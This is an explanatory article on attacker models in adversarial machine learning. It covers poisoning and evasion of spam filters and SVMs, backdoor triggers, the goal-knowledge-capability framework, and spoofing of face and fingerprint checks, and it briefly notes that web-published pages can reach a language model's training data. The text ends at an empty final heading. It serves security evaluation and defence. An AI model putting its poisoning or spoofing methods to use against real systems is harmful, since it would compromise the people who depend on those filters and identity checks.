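# Perfect-Knowledge and Limited-Knowledge Attackers in Machine Learning Security

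## How learning systems are trained and attacked

Before testing the security of a machine learning system, an evaluator defines an attacker model, which describes an imagined attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A perfect-knowledge, or white-box, attacker knows everything about the target that is relevant to the attack. A limited-knowledge attacker lacks some of this information, usually the training data and the trained model, and the setting is called grey-box or black-box depending on how much is missing. Both assumptions come from adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The field developed around spam filters, malware detectors and network monitors, which somebody always has a motive to fool, and its terms are now also used for image classifiers and language models.

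### A spam filter as a learning system

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, in this case legitimate mail and spam. The designer collects emails that people have already labelled, and a learning algorithm uses these training data to work out which words indicate spam. The algorithm needs each email as a list of numbers, called features. The simplest scheme ignores word order and has one feature for each word in a fixed vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not.

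A linear classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The filter marks the email as spam if the score is zero or more, and sends it to the inbox otherwise. The weights and the constant are the model's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2, "invoice" has a weight of −1.5, and b is −1. An email containing only "prize" scores 1 and goes to the spam folder. If the spammer adds "invoice", the score falls to −0.5 and the email goes to the inbox.

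A loss function measures how wrong the model is during training. One common choice is ln(1 + e^(−y·g(x))), where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. For an email with a score g(x) of 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the email is spam and about 1.31 if it is not. The learning algorithm looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over the training data. It usually does this with the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter grows. The algorithm moves all parameters a small step against the gradient, computes the gradient again and repeats. In the spam filter, a spam email that scored too low raises the weights of the words in it, and a legitimate email that scored too high lowers the weights of its words. Every training email therefore has some influence on the finished model, including those that an attacker wrote.

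An attacker can also use a gradient, but takes it with respect to the features instead of the parameters. This gradient is the direction of change in the input that changes the classifier's output fastest, as Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. For the linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, so anyone who knows the weights knows which words to add or remove first.

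The designer keeps some labelled emails out of training to use as test data. The filter's accuracy is the share of these emails that it classifies correctly. A false negative is spam that reaches the inbox, and a false positive is legitimate mail that the filter blocks.

A language model learns by the same method from a different task. In pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and nobody reads most of the text. Much of it comes from automatic crawls of the web such as Common Crawl, whose snapshots each hold billions of pages, according to Wollowski's *Large Language Models* (2025). One cleaned version contains 156 billion tokens of English, after filters removed duplicates, program code and sentences with words from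 a blocklist. Because so much of the text comes from the web, an outsider can reach a language model's training data by publishing a web page, much as a spammer reaches a filter's training data by sending mail. After pretraining, the model only continues text. Developers then post-train it on example conversations and on judgements of its answers. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates the change with a prompt from someone overwhelmed with work, which the pretrained model treats as a passage to continue and a later version of the same model treats as a question from a person.

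### The taxonomy of 2006 to 2011

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley made the first broad attempt to classify attacks on learning systems. They sorted attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. The influence is causative if the attacker alters training through the training data, and exploratory if the attacker leaves training alone and probes the finished classifier or sends it crafted inputs. The violation concerns integrity if hostile input passes as normal, and availability if the system makes so many errors that its owner can no longer use it. Specificity ranges continuously from targeted, where the attacker cares about one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate, where any error of the right kind will do.

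The group filled in this scheme with spam filter stories in Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), *The security of machine learning*:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The spammer sends harmless mail that shares its words with a coming spam campaign; the retrained filter lets the campaign through. | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words; the retrained filter blocks legitimate mail. |
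| Exploratory | The spammer disguises telltale words in the spam itself. | The attacker sends spam under the victim's address, and the bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |

Each of the four kinds of attack has a targeted and an indiscriminate variant, which makes eight classes. The paper illustrates the causative integrity attack with a toy example. The sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" contains the same words as the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", so a filter that ignores word order will accept the first once it has learned to accept the second. The exploratory availability attack barely involves the learning component. The paper found few real examples of it because, it argues, an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to deny people a service.

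In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a further violation, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information about its data or users. They also described in detail the group's best-known causative attack, on an open-source spam filter named SpamBayes. This filter scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate training mail, combines the word scores into a score for the message, and sorts the message into spam, legitimate or unsure. The attacker sends emails containing a huge list of words, sometimes a whole dictionary. The owner labels these emails as spam and the filter trains on them, which raises the spam score of every word on the list. The attack works mainly through rare words. A rare word's score is based on few training emails, so a handful of attack emails can shift it, and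 although any given rare word seldom recurs, most emails contain several. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) had found, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. The attacker did not need access to the filter itself or the ability to choose labels.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

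Later authors mostly replaced the Berkeley terms for influence with plainer ones, and Biggio and Roli match the old terms to the new. A causative attack is now called poisoning, which means adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. An exploratory attack is now usually called evasion, which means changing an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong. Evasion is a looser match because "exploratory" also covered probing a model for information, which today counts as a privacy attack.

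Poisoning attacks divide further by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning, such as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, aims to raise the model's errors in general. Integrity poisoning aims to change the model's behaviour in chosen cases and leave the rest normal. A backdoor is an integrity attack in which the model learns from poisoned data a behaviour that appears only when a trigger (a word, phrase or pattern) is present. In the example that Biggio and Roli reproduce, an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign carries the trigger. A backdoor attack therefore requires the attacker to poison the training data and somebody to present the trigger to the finished model.

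The meaning of "integrity" has broadened. In 2006 it referred to hostile inputs that a detector let through, a definition that requires a detector and a hostile class. A language model that writes text has neither, so only the broader sense, wrong behaviour in cases the attacker chooses, applies to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, still uses integrity, availability and privacy as main headings. These categories have held up fairly well, though one attack may now fall under two of them. For systems that generate content, the taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, and it adds a heading for misuse.

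### Why accuracy on test data is no guide under attack

Ordinary testing assumes stationarity, meaning that the data the system receives in use follow the same probability distribution, D, as the data the designer collected. Under this assumption, the average loss on the test data estimates the expected loss under D. Cross-validation, in which the designer repeatedly splits the collected data into training and test parts and averages the results, gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity. Because every split comes from the same collection, cross-validation cannot estimate the loss under a different distribution.

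An attacker deliberately breaks the stationarity assumption that training data and later inputs come from the same distribution D. In evasion, the later inputs come from a different distribution, which the attacker chose with the classifier in mind. In poisoning, the training data no longer follow D. Barreno and colleagues (2010) called learning under a broken stationarity assumption "the crux of the secure learning problem". Data also change for innocent reasons, as when people start to write about new subjects, but spammers change their messages specifically to get past filters. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began in 2005 to put their messages into attached images, where filters that analysed text could not find them. When filters learned to extract text from images, spammers covered the images with noise patterns. Testing a filter on the previous year's mail would not have revealed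 its weakness to either change.

Accuracy has a second weakness, which would remain even if the distribution did not change. It is an average, so errors on inputs that almost never occur hardly affect it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in their survey *SoK*, describe the extreme case, in which a classifier could reach 100% accuracy and still be wrong throughout the regions of input space that have zero probability under D. Natural data never fall in those regions, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that do. Backdoors closely fit this description. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary people do not write, a clean test set will not contain it, and the poisoned model can score as well as an unpoisoned one.

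In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli showed how much ordinary testing can miss. They trained eight spam filters on the earlier half of 20,000 real emails and tested them on the later half. The filters combined two linear learning methods with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer any of them. The researchers then simulated a spammer who knew every weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words per email, choosing those that lowered the spam score most. As the limit rose, the filters' performance fell at very different rates. The filter trained by logistic regression on the largest vocabulary clearly held out best. But all eight eventually let through all the test spam, after 30 to 50 changes per email depending on the filter.

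The simulation altered lists of features, not actual emails, so it did not test whether spam with 50 altered words would still work as advertising. It also assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter. A spammer who had to guess the weights might have needed many more changes, and the eight filters might have ranked differently.

### What the attacker knows, before 2013

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley followed standard security practice and assumed that the learning algorithm was common knowledge. They doubted that a designer would gain much by trying to keep the training data secret. In 2010 they treated knowledge as one of the attacker's capabilities. They supposed that the attacker knew the algorithm and often part or all of the training set, and they preferred overestimating the attacker to underestimating it. In 2011, Huang and colleagues from the same group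 discussed the attacker's knowledge separately, dividing it into knowledge of the algorithm, the features and the data. They appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also warned against assuming too much knowledge, because an attacker who knows everything can reconstruct the exact classifier, and a test against such an attacker may be too pessimistic.

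Their two case studies varied what the attacker knew. Against SpamBayes, an attacker who knew only the victim's language had to send a whole dictionary. One who knew which words are common in email could send a shorter list, and one who knew something about a particular message could target that message alone. In the other study, the attacker poisoned a detector of unusual traffic on a large computer network by adding spurious traffic while the detector was learning what was normal. The least informed attacker added traffic at random, a better informed one could see the traffic on a single compromised link, and the best informed one could see current and future traffic on every link, which is impossible but shows the limit of the method. The attacker who saw a single link raised the share of later attacks that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%, with an average increase of 10% in traffic.

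Earlier work did include measurements, so Biggio and colleagues were a little unfair when they wrote that its assumptions about knowledge had "only been qualitatively discussed". The three headings used by Huang and colleagues, algorithm, features and data, already applied to learning systems in general, but the degrees of knowledge in their case studies were specific to each application. Knowing a victim's language or the load on a network link is no help to the designer of, say, a fingerprint reader. The formal model of goal, knowledge and capability that appeared in 2013 and 2014 kept the three headings and added separate entries for the trained parameters and any feedback the attacker gets from the classifier.

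## 2012: Poisoning a support vector machine whose training data the attacker knows

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) studied an attacker who knows every example in the training set and uses that knowledge to calculate a damaging example to add. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, by contrast, needed almost no knowledge of its target. The 2012 attack treated poisoning as an optimization problem, an approach that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trace to this paper in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning gave the paper its Test of Time award. The committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022).

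### The support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) is, in its simplest form, a linear classifier with a score g(x), like the spam filter described earlier. Each input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the classes. Many boundaries may separate the training points, and training selects the one farthest from the nearest training point. This distance is called the margin.

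Real classes usually overlap, so practical SVMs let some training points lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, for a penalty. The penalty for one point is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. It is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and it grows steadily as the point moves the wrong way. Training minimizes

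½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ))

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, which is small when the margin is wide, and C, set by the designer, controls how much the penalties count. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training points on the margin's edge, inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary. With a function called a kernel, an SVM can also learn curved boundaries.

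For example, suppose a spam filter uses an SVM with one feature, the number of suspicious words in an email, and allows no training points inside the margin. Two legitimate training emails contain 1 and 2 suspicious words, and two spam emails contain 6 and 8. The boundary is at 4, halfway between 2 and 6. If an attacker adds an email with 10 suspicious words, labelled as spam, the boundary does not move. If the added email has 3 instead, the boundary moves to 2.5, and the filter will block a legitimate email that contains 3. An attacker who does not know where the training emails lie cannot tell which of these two emails would move the boundary.

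### An optimization inside an optimization

In the 2012 attack, the attacker adds one point x_c to the training data, with a label y_c fixed in advance, and looks for the position that maximizes

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ·f(xₖ; x_c))

The sum runs over a validation set of labelled examples that the attacker keeps out of training. The term f(xₖ; x_c) is the score that validation example xₖ receives from an SVM trained on the original data plus the added point x_c. The formula therefore contains one optimization inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses x_c to maximize the hinge loss on the validation set. In the inner problem, the learner minimizes its usual training objective on data that include x_c. The learner's response is predictable because it does not know about the attack and follows its normal procedure.

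Mathematicians call this kind of problem bilevel. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used the term the same year in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, where the attacker flips the labels of existing training points instead of adding new ones. They tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 training points by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month of computing. Biggio and his co-authors avoided such a search because their attack point can move continuously. A small move changes the trained SVM smoothly, as long as no training point crosses the edge of the margin. The attacker can therefore calculate which direction raises the validation loss fastest and move the point that way in small steps. This method may end at a local maximum, which is better than nearby positions but not necessarily the best overall.

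To compute the outer loss, the attacker needs labelled examples from the same source as the inputs the classifier will later receive. Training examples would be a poor substitute because the attacker wants errors on new data. To refit the SVM in the inner layer, the attacker needs the training set, the features, and the learning algorithm with its settings. As *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) explains, anyone who has all this can train an identical SVM and so learn its parameters. The attacker needs no feedback from the deployed classifier.

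Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the two-layer formulation to other learners and goals. Their attacker minimizes the sum of a risk, which is how far the learned model is from the one the attacker wants, and an effort, which is how much the attacker changes the training data. In one example, the attacker hides a warming trend in the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 yearly counts slopes downward, and the attacker alters the counts until it no longer does. If effort is the total size of the alterations, the solution requiring the least effort changes a single year. The formulation is still a standard test problem. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker perturbs the responses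 of 100 training points by at most 3% overall and more than doubles a regression model's error on a known validation set.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

The 2012 paper tested the attack on MNIST, a public collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The features were the 784 pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each classifier was an SVM with a linear kernel, trained to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. For each pair, the researchers drew 100 training images and 500 validation images at random, and measured the final error on MNIST's separate test images.

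In the runs shown, a single added image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started from an ordinary image of one digit labelled as the other, so the error at the first step shows the damage from one random label flip. The optimized image did considerably more damage. Optimization also straightened the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 and made the lower part of a 9 labelled as an 8 rounder.

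The result from adding one attack image to make a training set of 101, just under 1% of the data, was not typical. Biggio and colleagues wrote in the 2014 chapter that each of these images was the best of five searches from different starting points. A fully informed attacker could also run several searches and keep the best image, so the selection is not a flaw in the attack. But in a second experiment, which averaged over many random draws of the data and used no restarts, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training set to reach an error of 15–20%. The results also varied widely from draw to draw, which the researchers attributed to the small training and validation sets.

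The comparison with label flips is better supported than the size of the effect. Xiao and colleagues trained SVMs on 100 artificial points and found that flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error. When an optimization procedure chose the 20 labels, the error of an SVM with a curved boundary rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on one dataset and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Flipping the labels of the points farthest from the current boundary, without considering how the SVM would change as a result, did more harm than random flipping but less than the optimized choice. This suggests that accounting for the change in the SVM has some value of its own.

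Larger tests show that an SVM's vulnerability to poisoning depends heavily on the dataset. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran several newer attacks against linear SVMs, with a fully informed attacker and poison equal to 3% of the clean training data. The strongest attack raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on the MNIST pair 1 and 7, which the 2012 paper had also used, but by over 30 points on the Enron collection of emails. According to their analysis, a dataset resists poisoning when its classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker has little room in which to place points. They criticized several earlier evaluations for using very small samples of MNIST, as the 2012 experiment also did. The 15–20% result is therefore evidence that one well-chosen point can seriously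 damage an SVM trained on a small sample, but it does not reliably indicate how much poisoning harms SVMs in general.

### The assumption of known training data

Biggio and colleagues conceded in 2012 that knowing the training data is "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but gave two reasons for making it anyway. First, a real attacker might come close to the simulated one by using a surrogate training set drawn from the same distribution as the original. Second, the analysis shows the worst that an attacker could do, and that reason holds even if no real attacker could come close.

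The experiments did not test the surrogate set. The researchers again left it to future work in the 2014 chapter, although they thought an attacker on a computer network could easily record enough traffic to build one. A surrogate set might not have worked well for the digits, because an SVM trained on 100 images may depend on a few support vectors, and another 100 images would supply different ones. The wide variation between random draws also suggests that a point computed on a different sample could lose much of its effect. Studies from 2017 onward measured how well poison made against one model works on another.

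An attacker with less information cannot do better than one with more, so the worst-case argument is sound with respect to knowledge. But the 2014 chapter's claim that the analysis gives the maximum error rate an attacker can inflict is too strong. The search can stop at a local maximum, and it adds points one at a time without planning their joint effect. The 2012 paper itself called the method "arguably a crude algorithmic procedure". A fully informed attacker can reach the measured error, and a better search might reach a higher one. A rise in error to 20% therefore reveals a weakness, but a small rise does not show that the system is safe.

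The attacker in the experiment also had abilities that do not come from knowledge. The attack required control over labels, which the paper named as an important practical limitation. A spam filter usually takes its labels from its users, so a spammer can send any message but cannot make people mark it as legitimate. The dictionary attack avoided this problem because its emails only needed the label "spam". The attacker could also easily turn the calculated features into a real input, because the features of a digit image are its pixels. An attacker targeting a spam filter would still have to write an email with the calculated features.

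### Why the attacker needs a model

In the 2012 attack, the attacker scores each candidate point by the loss of a model trained with that point, so an attacker who cannot train the model cannot compare candidates. A dictionary attack requires no such calculation because its sender can follow a simple rule.

Perfect knowledge is harder to obtain for poisoning than for evasion. An evasion attacker targets a model that already exists, and may be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. A poisoner chooses a training point before the target model has been trained on it, so perfect knowledge means having enough information to predict that future model exactly. Any gap in the information makes the prediction less reliable. The attacker can fill the gaps with a surrogate model and run the same optimization, but this maximizes the surrogate's error. Whether the target's error also rises depends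 on how similar the two models are.

The learner in the 2012 experiment accepted every training point, but many systems first discard points that look unusual, so the attacker must also predict what will be discarded. Koh and colleagues found that such filtering defeated all the existing attacks they tried. They then assumed the attacker knew the filters and added them to the optimization as constraints. With 3% poison, the new attacks raised a linear SVM's error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24% despite the filtering. Their attacker also saw the test data in advance, though the attacks remained strong without that advantage.

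The calculation is difficult even with complete knowledge, because the attacker must refit the model at each step of the search. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) note that the computation needed for an exact solution grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For neural networks, researchers turned to approximations that avoid solving the inner training problem in full. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes these approximations.

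Cinà and colleagues also showed that an attacker can sometimes avoid solving the inner problem. Their method places mislabelled points where examples of the attacked class are densest, and it estimates the density from a separate sample of similar data. It uses neither the training set nor the model's parameters. Against linear SVMs trained on 400 MNIST images, it did about as much damage as the 2012 attack, and more in some settings. It took about 11 seconds to produce 100 points, while the 2012 attack took two to three minutes. Attacks that calculate their poison by refitting the learner therefore depend on a model, but not all poisoning does. The experiments covered only linear classifiers, and the attacker still needed data resembling the target's and control over the labels.

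## 2013 to 2014: The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability as a formal model

The 2012 experiment and other studies of the time each made assumptions about the attacker that suited their own purpose, so their results were hard to compare. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio et al., 2014) proposed a general form for these assumptions. The evaluator states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, works out the best attack available to that attacker, and builds a test that includes it. The paper was published in April 2014, but a preprint was available in 2013, and *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2013) already used its attacker model.

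The purpose of modelling the attacker is to find weaknesses before a system goes into use. Designers of spam filters had mostly waited for spammers to try a new trick, then studied it and retrained the filter. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) argue in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* that if designers simulate attacks in advance, real attackers will need more time, skill and resources to find a new weakness. They expect this to slow the arms race but not end it, because a simulation leaves out what the designer does not know about the attacker and what the attacker later changes.

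### Goal, knowledge and capability

The framework assumes that the attacker is rational and pursues a goal as well as their knowledge and capability allow. It expresses the goal as an objective function, a formula that assigns a number to every possible attack, and the attacker looks for the attack with the highest number. The idea comes from Laskov and Kloft's *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (2009). They formally specified a learner and an attacker's constraints, computed the optimal attack and derived an upper limit on the damage, using one type of anomaly detector as their example.

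To choose the function, the evaluator starts from the Berkeley taxonomy. In an indiscriminate integrity attack, the attacker might maximize the share of malicious inputs that the classifier lets through. In a targeted privacy attack, the attacker might try to get one user's fingerprint data with as few queries as possible. A spammer who only wants an email to pass could stop as soon as its score drops just below zero, but the filter's owner could then catch that email by moving the threshold slightly and accepting a few more false positives. Biggio and colleagues therefore assumed in the 2013 evasion paper that the attacker wants the lowest score the permitted changes can produce.

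The evaluator then describes the attacker's knowledge under five headings:

1. the training data, or part of them;
2. the feature set, meaning the way an email or a network packet becomes a list of numbers;
3. the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces, such as a linear SVM;
4. the trained parameters, such as the word weights of a spam filter;
5. feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it gives to inputs that the attacker submits.

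In the 2014 chapter on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues matched these headings to the steps of building and using a classifier, any of which could leak information: collecting data, extracting features, choosing a model, training it and using it. The headings overlap, however. An attacker who knows the first three items can often compute the fourth, and an evasion attacker who knows the second, third and fourth doesn't need the other two. The number of items an attacker knows is therefore a poor measure of how well informed the attacker is. Two combinations, perfect knowledge and limited knowledge, later became standard test settings.

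The chapter follows Kerckhoffs' principle and advises caution about results that depend on the attacker's ignorance. Evaluators therefore often assume that the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features.

Capability has four parts. The first is influence, meaning whether the attacker can alter the training data, the inputs the classifier later receives, or both. The second is the effect on the class priors, which are the proportions of the classes in the data. A spammer changes them by sending more spam. The third is how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones. The fourth is which features the attacker can change and by how much. In a malicious PDF file, for example, adding an object is easy, but removing one may corrupt the file. If the features count keywords, the attacker can raise the counts but not lower them.

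The model has no separate entry for the attacker's control over labels, although the 2012 attack depended on it. An evaluator can express this control indirectly by placing samples of one class in the other class's training data, but the model does not call for any justification of the assumption.

Once the evaluator has filled in the three parts, the attack strategy follows. It specifies how the class proportions change, what fraction of each class the attacker alters, and how the features of those samples change. Biggio and Roli later condensed this into a single optimization problem, which reads as follows in slightly different notation:

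S* = arg max J(S′, θ), over all S′ in Φ(S)

S stands for the samples the attacker starts with, such as ordinary spam emails, and Φ(S) contains every version of them that the attacker can produce. θ is what the attacker knows, and S* is the version that maximizes the objective function J. The attacker computes J from θ, while the evaluator measures the damage on the actual classifier. Both use the same classifier if the attacker has perfect knowledge, but an attacker who knows less may choose an attack that does less damage than another would have.

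### Building a test that contains the attack

Ordinary testing draws all samples from one distribution, D. During an attack, some samples still come from D and others come from the attacker. Biggio and colleagues described the data as a mixture of the two:

p(x | y) = p(x | y, A = true) · p(A = true | y) + p(x | y, A = false) · p(A = false | y)

Here x is a sample's list of features, y is its class, and A records whether the attacker has manipulated it. The untouched samples keep the distribution they have under D. The distribution of the manipulated samples rarely has a known formula, so the evaluator simulates a set of them and uses that instead.

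The evaluator uses the model to generate test sets for evasion and training sets for poisoning. For each new sample, the evaluator draws a class according to the class proportions, then randomly decides whether the sample is one the attacker has manipulated. The evaluator then picks a sample at random, with replacement, from the collection that matches both results.

Suppose that 60% of emails are spam and that the attacker alters a quarter of the spam. A test set of 1,000 emails will contain about 400 legitimate emails, 450 ordinary spam emails and 150 altered ones. If the filter catches 95% of the ordinary spam and 40% of the altered spam, it catches about 81% of all spam, compared with 95% in a test without altered emails. The evaluator can also set the altered share to 100% to isolate the effect of the attack, as in all three of the paper's applications.

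The procedure separates simulating an attack from measuring its effect. An evaluator can therefore generate the attack samples with any existing technique for disguising spam or camouflaging network traffic. The evaluator can also still use cross-validation by splitting the collected data as usual, adding the attack to each split and averaging the results.

The basic version assumes that the samples are independent. The 2012 poisoning attack breaks this assumption because the best position for each new point depends on the points already in the training set. In such cases, the evaluator first adds the untouched samples, then computes the attack samples one at a time. The model can also be extended to cover several simultaneous attacks, with a separate variable for each, and legitimate data that change over time.

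### The security evaluation curve

The result of a test at one attack strength may depend heavily on the strength chosen. The evaluator therefore repeats the test while raising the limit on the attacker's capability, and plots the classifier's performance against that limit. Biggio and Roli call the plot a security evaluation curve. Attack strength may be the number of words changed in an email, the amount of change to an image or the number of poisoned samples. The curve starts at zero strength, with the result of an ordinary test. A gentler decline from there indicates a more robust classifier.

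The curves for two classifiers can cross, as in a hypothetical example from Biggio and Roli where the classifier that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate one as the attack grows stronger. The designer then has to judge how strong an attack to expect, which the curves don't show. The attacker's knowledge is fixed along each curve, so comparing levels of knowledge requires a curve for each level. In the 2014 chapter, the last step of an evaluation is to repeat it at other levels of knowledge or capability.

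Researchers still use such curves for evasion attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends basing evaluations on what it calls the robustness–perturbation curve, which shows the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly as the permitted change grows. Standard evaluations report only the accuracy at one fixed limit on the change. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes how to compare attacks using the curve. On the same model, the more effective attack leaves a smaller area under it. As with the 2012 attack, a curve measured with an imperfect attack may make the model look more robust than it is.

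### Three systems and three attackers

Biggio and colleagues tried out the framework on a spam filter, an identity check and a network intrusion detector. Their assumptions differed considerably:

| | Spam filter | Identity check by face and fingerprint | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get as much spam as possible through | Be accepted as a particular user | Get as many intrusions as possible through |
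| Training data | Would add nothing | Knows only the identity of the targeted user | Unknown |
| Features | Known | Knows which traits the system checks | Known |
| Algorithm and kind of decision function | Known | Unknown | Knows that the detector learns from normal traffic alone |
| Trained parameters | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feedback | Would add nothing | None | None |
| Capability | Changes a limited number of words in every spam email | Fakes one of the two traits | Supplies up to half of the training data |

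### Spam: the attacker knows the classifier

The spam test described earlier uses eight linear filters and 20,000 emails. The spammer knows the vocabulary, every word's weight and the threshold. If a linear filter's features are all 0 or 1, the spammer can find the best attack without a search. The spammer goes through the vocabulary from the largest absolute weight to the smallest and makes every change that lowers the score until reaching the limit.

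In the earlier example filter, "prize" has a weight of 2, "invoice" has −1.5 and the constant is −1. If the word "winner" is added with a weight of 1, an email containing "prize" and "winner" scores 2. Disguising "prize" lowers the score to 0, which the filter still marks as spam. Adding "invoice" as a second change lowers it to −1.5, and the email goes to the inbox. No other pair of changes gives a lower score. Because the method finds the lowest possible score for every email, the test gives the true worst case for these features and this limit, whereas the 2012 poisoning attack was not guaranteed to find the worst case.

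The researchers measured how much spam each filter caught across all thresholds at which it blocked at most 10% of legitimate mail. This measure fell to zero after 30 to 50 word changes, so making the filter stricter would not have helped unless its owner was willing to block more than a tenth of legitimate mail.

The useful part of the curve for the designer is before that point. The eight filters differed clearly only under attack, so the designer could choose the one that did best at every attack strength without losing accuracy on ordinary mail.

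### Biometrics: the attacker does not know the decision function

The second system verifies a person's identity with a camera and a fingerprint sensor. The user claims an identity, and the system compares their face and fingerprint with the stored records for that identity. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and a fusion rule combines the two scores into one decision. Many people believed that such a system was safer than one that checked a single trait, because an impostor would have to fake both.

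The researchers tested a widely used fusion rule, the likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of seeing the face and fingerprint scores from a genuine user by the probability of seeing them from an impostor, and accepts the person if the result reaches a threshold. The simulated attacker knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but not the decision function or its parameters, and gets no feedback. The attacker fakes either the face or the fingerprint and presents their own for the other trait.

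Making hundreds of fake fingers would have been laborious, so the researchers assumed a perfect fake, which receives the same score as the real trait. They then simulated an attack by replacing one of an impostor's two scores with a genuine user's score. The scores came from a public dataset of 517 users, with 517 genuine pairs of scores and 266,772 impostor pairs. At a threshold where the system accepted 90% of genuine users, it accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. A perfect fake face raised that false acceptance rate to 10%, and a perfect fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%.

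One fake can be enough because an excellent match on one trait can outweigh a poor match on the other. The rule treats the two scores as independent, so it multiplies a ratio for the fingerprint by a ratio for the face. Suppose a fingerprint score is 1,000 times as likely to come from the genuine user as from an impostor, and a face score is 50 times as likely to come from an impostor as from the genuine user. The combined ratio is 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 in favour of the genuine user.

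In this example, it matters little that the attacker doesn't know the decision function. Knowing it might help the attacker choose which trait to fake, but it could not improve a perfect copy. The questionable assumption is about capability, namely that the attacker can make perfect fakes, which the 2014 paper itself acknowledged might be too pessimistic.

*Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) examined the scores of fakes that had actually been made, including fingers cast in gelatin or latex, printed photographs and wearable masks. Most scored somewhere between an impostor's own trait and the genuine one. In a new test, the likelihood ratio rule, set to reject 2% of genuine users, accepted 37.8% of fake fingerprints and 3.1% of fake faces on average. The data and the threshold both differed from those of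 2014, so comparing the two sets of results does not show how far the first test overestimated the danger. The results also varied widely from run to run. But the system accepted almost no impostors who used no fakes, so the main conclusion, that one fake trait is often enough to be accepted, still holds for fingerprints.

Excessive pessimism can also lead to a worse design. The 2016 study included a fusion rule built to withstand perfect fakes, and this rule accepted 49.8% of the same fake fingerprints, more than the ordinary rule did. The variation between runs makes the size of that difference uncertain. As an alternative, Biggio and colleagues simulated fakes of adjustable quality, with the score

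α · (genuine score) + (1 − α) · (impostor score)

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. If α is always 1, the fake is perfect, and if it is always 0, the attacker might as well have used no fake. The evaluator can shift the distribution of α to match known materials or to represent fakes that nobody has made yet. The quality of the fake then becomes a measure of attack strength, and the single pessimistic figure becomes a range.

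### Intrusion detection: the attacker knows little and poisons the training data

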